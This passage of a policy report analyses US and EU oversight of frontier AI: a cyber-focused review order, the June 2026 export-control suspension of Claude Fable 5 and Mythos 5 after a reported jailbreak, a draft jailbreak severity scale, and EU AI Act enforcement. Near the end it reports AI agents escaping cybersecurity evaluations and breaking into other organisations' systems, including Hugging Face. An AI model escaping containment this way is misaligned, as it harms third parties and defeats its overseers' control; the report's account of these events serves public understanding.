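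The order gives developers a part in choosing partners, which partly guards against political favouritism. But a developer may favour its best customers, and neither the developer nor the government has to explain why it rejected an applicant. The Federation wants NIST to consult the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria based on what an organisation does. A small water company, for example, could then at least see whether it qualified. The government could publish the criteria without naming the partners, which would avoid giving thieves a list of targets.

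### Only cyber

The order's threshold does not cover biology, chemistry or a model's ability to evade human control, all of which the 2023 definition of a dual-use model included. A model that greatly helped a novice with a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not meet the threshold. The Congressional Research Service lists narrow criteria among the reasons the review may miss risks.

The best defence of a cyber threshold is that cyber risk was the most urgent and among the easiest to measure, and that the testing centre's voluntary agreements already cover biological and chemical weapons. The strongest general models also tend to be strong in several fields, so a cyber threshold will cover many of them, though it would miss a specialised biological model. The August framework's reference to "national security risks" may be broader than the order, but the term has no clear definition,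 and the order's text supports only the cyber capability benchmark.

### Models as targets for theft

Theft from federal systems could expose more than the models themselves. The Congressional Research Service expects that participating companies may face probing questions about how they built and tested their models, and the answers would be valuable to a thief or a competitor even without the weights.

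The risk from theft depends on whether the government holds a copy of the model's weights. A thief who takes a copy can run the model indefinitely and remove its safeguards. If officials instead connect to the model on the developer's computers, the weights stay there, and a stolen login gives access only until someone notices. The reported rule about storing models in high-security environments suggests that the government holds at least some copies.

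One reason to accept that danger is that running a classified test on a developer's own servers could expose the questions to the developer's staff. Moving the model to the government is probably safer for tests about unknown flaws in military systems. Remote access would be enough for all other tests and would require fewer copies of the model.

The reported precautions are sensible but incomplete. Limiting staff access reduces the number of people a foreign intelligence service could recruit, although involving several agencies in a review raises it again. Logs help identify who copied a model, but they can't recover the copy. Axios' account mentions no requirement to delete the model when the review ends. Without one, stored models would accumulate with each review, and a single break-in could expose models from several companies.

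### How much needs to be secret

The case for a classified benchmark is strong. If the test questions were public, a developer could train a model on them or tune it to score just below the threshold. Publishing them might also reveal which attacks the government knows about and which of its systems are weak. De Mooy, one of the framework's sharper critics, accepts that some technical detail should stay classified.

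But the order classifies only the benchmarking process. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) notes that the order neither requires nor forbids publishing the framework, and that the White House declined to comment on its reasons for not doing so. De Mooy points to export controls as a better model. For decades the government published thresholds, such as the length of encryption keys, so that companies knew their obligations, while keeping its assessment methods secret. It could likewise publish a rough screen for AI models and keep the detailed tests classified.

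Keeping the framework secret also harms competition. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition from left and right wants the framework published and that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A company that has seen the rules can plan a launch around them, while one that hasn't must guess whether to volunteer for review, and its investors or customers may ask why its model lacks a review that a larger competitor's model has had. Even if nobody intends this, it would favour the same firms as deliberate regulatory capture would.

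Publication would also make it easier to check the government's conduct. De Mooy cites reports that, days after the signing, the administration ordered the testing centre to stop publishing. If that is correct, the public lost its main source of official American test results just as the government gained more influence over releases. De Mooy suggests publishing yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long each review took and how it ended. These figures would not help anyone attack a network, and they would show whether the 30-day period had become 10 or 60 days in practice.

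## The 18-day suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before it could let any foreign national use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that night. The US government had never before used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model that the public was already using, according to Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*. The main events were:

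- Before launch: the US government, UK AISI and private testers try to break Fable 5's safeguards.
- 9 June: Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to partners in Project Glasswing.
- 11 June: Amazon's chief executive tells the Treasury Secretary that Amazon's researchers have found a jailbreak.
- 12 June: Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sends the letter, and Anthropic shuts both models down worldwide.
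- 26 June: Lutnick exempts a list of approved organisations, for Mythos 5 only.
- 30 June: the government withdraws the controls, and Fable 5 returns to the public the next day.

### Three days on sale

Before the launch, Anthropic's staff, the two governments and several private organisations spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, although Anthropic disclosed at launch that UK AISI had made progress towards one in a short first test. Anthropic had told the government several times about the planned release. Officials did not object, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

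Amazon's researchers then found a way past some of the safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the officials encouraged Jassy to raise it with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and that the two spoke that day.

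Accounts of that Friday differ. Officials say they spent hours asking Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Washington time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" but giving no further details. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and Fable 5 was offline by about 10 p.m. Even by the officials' account, Anthropic had less than a day to respond.

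### Why an order about foreigners cut off Americans

Lutnick's letter, which News Times (2026) quotes from a Bloomberg report, required an "individually-validated license" for each transfer of the models to a foreign national anywhere in the world, but it did not order a shutdown. Under the export rules, a foreign national is anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The requirement therefore covered a French student using Fable 5 in Boston on a visa, but not a French engineer there with a green card.

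Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. An internet address shows roughly where a user is but not their immigration status, so blocking foreign countries would not have been enough. The order took effect immediately, and Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties for breaking it. Anthropic could comply that evening only by cutting off everyone. Officials could have given the company time to build an identity check if they had wanted Americans to keep the models.

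The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that this could have locked out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

### What the jailbreak showed

Officials feared that the jailbreak gave the public some of the hacking ability that Anthropic had kept for vetted partners. David Sacks, who still advised the administration, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Another official told Axios that other models did not pose the same threat because they had not reached Mythos's level.

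According to Nolan, Semafor reported that the government also suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. The basis for this suspicion is unclear, and Anthropic said officials never raised Chinese access with the company. Anthropic was keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days, partly to investigate jailbreaks, so it could have searched for signs of such a group if officials had asked.

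In its first statement, Anthropic said that the government had given it only verbal evidence and that the flaws the model had found were minor and already known. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which Anthropic published after reviewing Amazon's report with Amazon and the government, says that Fable 5 had identified a number of software flaws and, in one case, had written code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic gave the same work to other models, weaker ones, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit demonstration.

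This is good evidence that the results in Amazon's report gave an attacker very little uplift, but weaker evidence about the jailbreak itself. If the code Amazon used contained only easy flaws, strong and weak models would score the same on it. Officials needed to know whether the same method would also make Fable 5 find flaws that weaker models miss.

Anthropic's deliberately broad classifiers also block a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests, so a small failure lets through one of those instead of something dangerous. According to Anthropic, Amazon's method got requests in this margin past the classifiers but exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart. The whole dispute depends on this claim, and Anthropic's post gives less detail to support it than for the comparison with other models.

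Anthropic shared Amazon's report with Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. She said the model had given the kind of help defenders need from AI.

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, tested both the launch safeguards and the improved ones. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed both were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, Commerce's testers thought highly of the same safeguards that Commerce had treated as a reason to stop the model. But strong safeguards can still have a weak spot. Anthropic also benefits from the verdict, and it doesn't describe CAISI's tests or quote its findings.

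Anthropic's new classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but that is little evidence of how well it would block a new one. Officials had reportedly insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible. UK AISI has found a way around the safeguards of every system it has tested, so a government that enforced this standard evenly would have to take every frontier model off the market.

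### Other reasons for the order

The National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan describe. The administration had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations, many of them foreign, that would get access to Mythos. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the AI company had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked.

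This may explain why the order covered Mythos 5. Vetted partners were already using that model with fewer safeguards, so a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards was hardly a reason to cut off their access. Cutting it off makes more sense if officials were worried about who those partners were.

Many people suspected that the export order was retaliation. Earlier in the year Anthropic had refused contract terms that would have let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful purpose, because it wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then labelled it a supply-chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to remove the company. Sacks denied any connection. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, could not tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme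 national-security hawkery".

In August a federal judge struck down the Pentagon's label and held that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). But a divided appeals panel in Washington has let the Pentagon exclude Claude from its supply chain, and Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider, as Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports. These cases concern military purchasing, so they don't settle why Commerce acted in June. Two weeks after the letter, the administration also asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, which suggests that it was really worried about powerful models. But unlike OpenAI, which received a request before launch, Anthropic had to withdraw a product already on sale.

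### When a competitor raises the alarm

Amazon is an unlikely suspect for sabotage because it has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and sells access to Claude through its cloud service, although it also develops its own AI models. Amazon told Anthropic about the jailbreak, and Jassy told Bessent that the hacking abilities of every developer's frontier models were a concern. A source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model. No public evidence shows that Jassy wanted or expected export controls.

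Axios reports that at least five other companies called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, but it does not name them. Some may have been Anthropic's direct rivals, and nobody outside the government can check what the companies said or what they stood to gain.

The same process would have worked for a rival acting in bad faith. A competing developer has the skill to find jailbreaks and a reason to describe them in the worst terms. It wouldn't need to lie, because every frontier model has some weakness to report. The government moved from Jassy's call to a worldwide shutdown in about a day, which left little time to tell a serious warning from an exaggerated one.

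Officials could have guarded against this by trying the same tasks on competing models before they acted. That should not have taken long, since Anthropic said on the evening of 12 June that it had already confirmed other models had the same level of ability. Officials could also have given Anthropic the written complaint and required each caller to declare its commercial interests. They should still want such calls, because a large cloud provider may well notice a real danger first, but they should respond to a complaint by running a test before they act on it.

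### How remote use became an export

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the second from a law firm, set out the legal basis for the letter. It has five steps:

1. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of dual-use goods, software and technology. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this through the Export Administration Regulations.
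2. Under those regulations, BIS can send a company an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that the company now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. It takes effect without public consultation.
3. Lutnick cited two powers. One, in the Act, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other, in the regulations, covers items that might reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.
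4. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export".
5. Commerce treated letting someone use a model over the internet as a release of the model.

The first four steps use existing tools, even if Lutnick stretched some of them. Commerce has fairly regularly sent "is informed" letters about sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Such letters usually concern specific counterparties, but this one covered every foreign national.

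The fifth step is new and the hardest to defend. An Anthropic employee who works directly with the weights probably receives the technology, but a customer only sends questions and gets answers, and the weights never leave Anthropic's servers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote use of cloud software is not an export, provided that no technology or source code is transferred. In 2016 it added that merely having potential access to technology is not a release. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. As Mayer Brown argues, Congress would hardly need such a bill if Commerce already had that power.

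Commerce could reply that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which Anthropic itself has often warned about. *Is Access to Fable an Export?* answers by comparing distillation to reverse-engineering ordinary software. A skilled person can sometimes recover source code from a finished program, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes finished programs. It would be strange if the possibility of slow, partial copying counted for AI models but not for other software.

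Rozenshtein suggests instead that some of a model's answers might themselves be controlled technology, for example if they help to build tools for cyberattacks. This reading fits the government's concern better. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models without identifying any dangerous kind of answer, so it also blocked foreigners from making harmless requests, such as asking for a recipe.

The military intelligence rule is a poor fit too, because it applies to listed countries, whereas the order applied equally to Canadians. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but it found no precedent for imposing a worldwide licence requirement on that basis. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground" and might also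 conflict with the constitutional protection of speech, which some courts have extended to published code. Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, considered the legal framework at least plausible.

No court has decided who is right. Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers, sued on 23 June because its developers in Canada had lost access to the models. It asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside, according to CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access*. Legion dropped the case after the government withdrew the controls, Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*. Commerce therefore remains free to make the same claim about another model. Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, had asked in Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs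 on Anthropic's advanced models* what would stop the government from doing the same to OpenAI.

Anthropic was not a party to the suit and publicly thanked the administration for working to resolve the matter. A company that needs officials' permission to restore its product has good reason not to sue them, so this power is hard to test in court.

Four members of Congress, two from each party, also asked Lutnick for the evidence in a letter of 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether the ability was unique to Anthropic's models, whether Commerce had tested other models to the same standard, and what would persuade it to lift the order. They also asked whether Commerce had followed the consultation process that the Act requires before it controls an emerging technology. An agency that has decided on good evidence should be able to answer most of these questions, if necessary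 in the classified briefing that the letter offered.

### What users and defenders lost

Anthropic said the recall affected a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Most of them still had access to AI, though of lower quality, because the company's other models stayed online. Legion called its harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", but a plaintiff seeking an urgent order has a strong incentive to describe its losses this way. The British MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5 when it became unavailable.

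The loss to defenders was more serious in principle, though there is no public count of the flaws that went unfound because of it. Glasswing partners lost Mythos 5 three days after they received it. They could presumably go back to the older Mythos Preview, which the order did not cover. Approved American organisations began to regain Mythos 5 after two weeks, but on 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access for foreign partners. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes the cyber capabilities of American allies as "stunted" by the loss.

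Some of the damage may outlast the order. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and said that other people can unplug infrastructure they control. Allies who draw the same lesson may prefer open-weight models, which no government can switch off, but that would put more of the world's AI use outside any staged release.

Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could make developers less willing to be open with the government. That would seriously harm a testing system that relies on voluntary access. Anthropic had shown the government its model and announced its plans, and the government still recalled the model three days after launch.

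### Caution or premature restriction

On the Friday afternoon, officials had a reasonable case for a short pause. Ten days earlier, Anthropic had doubted that any developer's safeguards were good enough for a public release. Two days after Fable 5's launch, a major technology company reported a way past its protections, and officials could not yet know how much the jailbreak exposed. A short suspension is also much easier to reverse than an attack on a bank.

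That argument weakened as the days passed. Testers could have compared Fable 5 with other models over a weekend, and Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. Yet the talks reached an impasse by the following Tuesday, and the public did not get Fable 5 back for another two weeks. The order also covered a second model that the jailbreak did not involve, and it applied to the citizens of every allied country.

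A narrower measure was probably available. Fable 5 already passed suspicious requests to a weaker model, so Anthropic could have sent almost all cybersecurity questions to that model while testers examined the jailbreak, and kept Fable 5 available for everything else. Anthropic could have offered this on the Friday. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing it as isolated.

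On the public evidence, a pause of a few days for Fable 5 was defensible, but the order Lutnick issued was premature. Secret evidence could change this judgement, especially proof that a hostile group had used the jailbreak to do something weaker models can't. But the government lifted every control once Anthropic had blocked one technique and promised closer cooperation, which would be surprising if officials had such proof.

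### The terms of return

The models came back in stages. In a letter of 26 June, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress" and that appropriate safeguards were in place. The letter removed the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", Axios reported. Mythos 5 therefore returned before Fable 5, although it had fewer safeguards. This order is consistent with staged access, since the first users were vetted organisations that defend critical infrastructure, but the public had to wait for the safer model.

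When the remaining controls ended, Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. He said the aims were alignment across the government and stronger American leadership in AI. Only four weeks earlier, Executive Order 14409 had ruled out interpreting its review as a licensing requirement. "Approve" fairly describes what happened to Fable 5, and the two aims are much broader than fixing a jailbreak.

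Anthropic made four commitments:

- For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it will give government testers expanded early access to both the model and its safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help them.
- It will quickly tell the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and let it test the new safeguards built in response.
- It will set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for government testing.
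- It will work with the government and other developers towards a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Early access to the safeguards lets officials test the model with them as well as without them. Free computing power and expert help would let CAISI do more with its small budget, but would also make it more dependent on a company it tests.

The commitments would not, however, have prevented the June crisis. Government testers had already attacked Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and officials had not objected to the release. The crisis began with a new finding after release, when nobody had agreed how serious a jailbreak must be before the government steps in. The commitments bind only Anthropic, so they don't oblige the government to show its evidence, test a complaint or decide by a deadline.

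### Rating a jailbreak

At the start of July Anthropic published an early draft of a severity scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Four scores determine the level:

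- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- Breadth: how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on.
- Ease of weaponisation: how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker can learn the technique.

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Otherwise, the scorer adds up the four scores to get a provisional level, which reviewers may raise but not lower. They might raise it, for example, if the jailbreak exposed a critical flaw in widely used software or if no fix was likely soon. Reviewers need this discretion because the total can be misleading. A jailbreak that is public and easy to use but helps attackers only slightly could otherwise rate as high as a much more dangerous one that only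 its finder knows about.

Anthropic illustrates the first score with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell just before then would have scored high, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. Severity therefore falls as other tools improve, even if the model's behavior doesn't change.

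According to Anthropic, weaker models could do everything in the Amazon report, so the capability gain was zero and the jailbreak was CJS-0. An official who believed that the method could also unlock Mythos-level abilities would score it much higher. The scale would have narrowed the argument in June, but not settled it. The remaining question would have been whether the method could unlock those abilities, which testers can check by running it on harder targets.

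The result would still depend on who did the scoring. Developers benefit from low scores and their rivals from high ones, and both groups are helping to write the scale. Gleave's *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* describes how developers respond to FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for many leading developers. They listen to its findings, but they dispute how severe the problems are, set their own timetables for fixing them and don't guarantee that they will act. The draft names no independent scorer. It also doesn't specify the score at which a government may take a model away from the public, which was the number that mattered most in June.

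## The European Union's legal duties and enforcement powers

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce the models' risks, whereas Executive Order 14409 only invites American developers to take part in a review. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine developers that neglect these duties and force a model off the market. Each developer first assesses its model and decides whether to release it, without needing the Commission's approval, but the Commission can intervene if it disagrees. The Commission's AI Office does most of this supervision.

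### Which models the strict rules cover

The EU AI Act has basic rules for general-purpose models and stricter ones for those "with systemic risk". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can produce language or turn text into images or video. A model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under Article 51, any model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to meet this standard.

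Developers have to count nearly all the computing that contributed to a model's abilities. For example, if a company generates 100 samples of private training data and keeps the best 10, it counts the computing used to generate all 100. But when it distils a larger model into a smaller one, it doesn't have to count the computing that trained the larger model. A distilled model could therefore keep much of a frontier model's ability and stay below the threshold. The Commission can still designate such a model as having systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts.

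Article 52 gives a developer two weeks to notify the Commission once a model crosses the threshold or the developer learns that it will. The Commission expects developers to estimate whether a model will cross the threshold before the main training run begins. It can therefore learn of a model before it has been trained, much earlier than American officials are entitled to. The Commission must also publish a list of systemic-risk models, while the American process allows a review to stay secret.

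A developer can contest the strict duties by arguing that its model is not among the most advanced. It can't avoid them by pointing to good safeguards, because the Commission treats those as a way of managing the risk. The duties still apply while the Commission considers the argument, and the Commission must hear the developer and give reasons before rejecting it. The standard for "most advanced" rises as models improve, so the Commission could release an ageing model from the strict duties even though its training compute hasn't changed. This partly corrects for the tendency of a fixed compute threshold to cover more and more ordinary models.

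### What a developer does before release

Developers of systemic-risk models have four duties under Article 55. As summarised by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, they must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and secure the model against digital and physical threats. The duties have applied since August 2025, but developers of models already on the market at that time have until August 2027 to comply.

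The Act says little about how to carry out these duties. The details are in the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), where GPAI stands for general-purpose AI. Developers can sign the Code voluntarily, and most of the relevant ones have, including OpenAI and Anthropic. A signatory goes through roughly these steps:

1. It runs lighter evaluations at set points during development.
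2. Shortly before release, it assesses each systemic risk in full against risk tiers that it defined in advance.
3. It goes ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable.
4. It sends the AI Office a model report, which sets out the risks, the analysis behind them and the measures taken against them.
5. After release, it keeps monitoring the model and repeats the full assessment before it updates the report.

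The law firm Gilbert + Tobin describes the lighter early tests as a way to build an "always on" safety culture. A developer that finds a dangerous ability halfway through training also has more time to prepare for it than one that finds it a week before launch.

The assessment covers chemical, biological and nuclear harm, cyber offences, harmful manipulation, and AI acting outside human control. This is much broader than the American order's cyber threshold. A risk tier is a level of danger, usually defined by what the model can do. In biology, for example, a model at one tier might explain published methods, while a model at the next might help a novice carry them out. A template from the evaluator METR (2025) for companies that follow the Code includes a place to estimate when their models will reach higher tiers. These forecasts are useful to officials, who might otherwise not learn of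 a new danger until the model report arrives.

The Code's main weakness in guarding against capture by the reviewed firm is that the developer draws up the tiers and decides what counts as acceptable, so it can set itself a lenient test and pass. But the Code requires the developer to justify its choices in documents that officials can read, so a tier much weaker than a competitor's should stand out.

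The Code also calls for signatories to use qualified independent evaluators as well as their own staff, unless the new model is no riskier than one already assessed or the developer looked early for suitable evaluators and found none. The first exception spares companies from repeating work on minor versions. The second is harder to police, because a company that doesn't want outside evaluators has little reason to search hard for them. The European Commission has said it will make allowances in enforcement because outside evaluation is a young field and methods may be inconsistent.

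According to the law firm BCLP, the model report must reach the AI Office before the model goes on the market. The developer doesn't have to wait for an answer, so the model may already be in wide use while the AI Office is still reading about a serious danger. The Code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents, such as two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

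### What the Commission can do

The Act gives the Commission a series of powers over general-purpose models, and national regulators do not share them.

| Power | When the Commission may use it |
|---|---|
| Request documents and information (Article 91) | When it needs them to assess compliance |
| Test the model itself (Article 92) | When the information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks |
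| Request measures to reduce a risk (Article 93) | When its own evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" |
| Request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93) | When "necessary and appropriate" |
| Fine the developer (Article 101) | When the developer breaks the rules or defies a request, intentionally or negligently |

A company that refuses a request made under these powers can be fined. Under Article 101, the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies once turnover passes €500 million, so a developer with turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

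Article 93 sets more specific conditions for requesting a safeguard than for recalling a model. The Commission must run its own evaluation before it requests a safeguard, but a recall only has to be necessary and appropriate. In practice, EU law's general proportionality requirement should make a recall harder to justify. The Commission can also settle a case by making a developer's commitments legally binding, whereas Anthropic's commitments to the US government after the Fable suspension were not legally binding.

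The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure for using these powers. Officials may demand as much access as the developer's own employees have, including to the weights, the source code and the computers that run the model. They may also require the developer to switch off any logging that would record the officials' activity. American and British testers depend on what a developer agrees to share, so on paper the Commission has the strongest testing rights of the three.

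Switching off the logs keeps the test questions from the developer, but it also removes a record that might show someone stealing the model.

The Commission can hire outside experts for its tests. In judging their independence, it must consider any contracts with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months, along with shared ownership, management or staff. The developer may object to an expert it considers unsuitable. These rules guard against influence from both the reviewed firm and its rivals. They could exclude experienced evaluators, many of whom have worked for developers, but the Commission only has to consider such contracts and can still accept some experts who have had them.

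In an emergency, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including one that keeps a model off the market. This is the closest the EU comes to a veto before release. The Commission needs an urgent risk of serious damage and evidence that, at first sight, the developer has broken the Act, so it could not use this power against a dangerous model whose developer had followed every rule. The European power is harder to misuse than the American one, because Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter to Anthropic needed no finding that the company had broken a rule. But the article on interim measures sets no maximum duration, and an open-ended order could harm users as much as the American order did.

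Developers have better protection when the Commission wants to fine them. They get at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings and can submit up to 50 pages plus supporting evidence. Their outside lawyers and technical experts can see most of the file. This makes it hard to punish a company on evidence it has never seen, which Anthropic says happened in June.

Companies that build products on someone else's model, known as downstream providers, can also complain about the model's developer through a channel the Commission opened on 31 July 2026. Some complainants may also compete with the developer, as Amazon does with Anthropic, but a complaint must give reasons.

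### Dialogue first, then letters

The Commission has mostly relied on talks so far. On its AI Act Service Desk, the Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" as its preferred first tool and says it may use formal powers where those are not enough. The dialogues began in the year when the duties applied but fines did not yet apply.

The first public test of the new powers concerns agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that escaped from cybersecurity evaluations and broke into other organisations' systems, including those of the AI platform Hugging Face. Both companies told the Commission about the incidents before making them public, according to *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* in The Indian Express. Officials said on 31 July that they might follow up more formally.

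On 9 October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for digital technology, convened the scientific panel, whose members include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that the AI Office followed the panel's advice and asked Anthropic and OpenAI about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, citing Euronews, adds that the Commission had found the companies' voluntary accounts insufficient. It also says that the Commission can send either a simple request or a formal decision, and that it was not publicly known which it had used.

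KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic eventually received two requests each from the Commission and that their replies arrived on 24 November. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, whether any had affected European companies, and how the two companies had since changed their risk assessments.

According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, people familiar with the matter said in early December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, though the decision could slip to January. A spokesperson confirmed only that officials had sent requests for information and were assessing the replies. Opening proceedings would start the process that can end in a fine, but would not establish that either company broke the law. The Commission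 has so far imposed no penalty.

This record is thin, which is unsurprising for powers that are four months old. It is also too early to tell whether the preference for dialogue reflects good judgement or reluctance to confront large American companies. Bloomberg points out that an investigation could increase tensions with President Trump, who has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms.

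### Does the Act cover a model that is still in testing?

The planned cases depend on whether the Act applies to what the agents did, which is legally unsettled. Article 2(8), as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market or into service. Some lawyers think this exclusion applies because the agents escaped during tests.

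Punto Informatico reports that an unnamed Commission official interpreted the rules differently. The official said the Commission would not apply them during testing, but they would apply if a model escaped the test and affected the EU market, as the official said had happened with Hugging Face.

This makes sense as policy, but the wording of Article 2(8) gives it only limited support. The article doesn't mention escapes. It does withhold the exemption from testing "in real world conditions", and an agent that attacks a real company is acting in the real world. But that phrase seems to describe trials that a developer deliberately sets up outside the laboratory, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic meant to run contained tests.

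The Commission has a better argument if it concentrates on the developer's duties. The exemption in Article 2(8) covers only the period before a model reaches the market, so a company can't rely on it for tests of a model already on sale. If a model later goes on sale, the Commission treats its development, release and use as one lifecycle starting with the main training run, and expects risk assessment throughout. KultureGeek notes that Article 55 also covers risks from a model's development. On this view, the company would be at fault for failing to assess and control a risk during development. Bloomberg's sources describe the possible case in similar terms.

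The companies can reply that "any" testing includes all testing, and that the Commission's guidelines can't narrow an exemption in the Act itself. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Whether the exemption applies may also depend on whether the model involved in each incident was already on sale.

A related dispute is whether the Act covers models that a developer uses internally for months without selling them. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo (2025) notes that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. Companies may also use their best models to help build the next ones. If the Act did not cover internal use, the most capable models could stay outside it for much of the time they are in use.

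The argument for excluding internal use is simple. Article 2(1) applies to general-purpose models that a developer places "on the market", and a model that stays inside the company is not on the market. Pistillo's main answer has three steps:

1. To do useful work inside a company, a model usually has to be part of a larger AI system with tools and permissions.
2. Putting such a system into service can include supplying it for the company's own use.
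3. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, treats a model as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system that it then puts into service.

The recital makes an exception for purely internal processes that don't affect other people's rights and aren't essential to a product or service for others. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), that exception does not cover systemic-risk models, the ones most relevant here.

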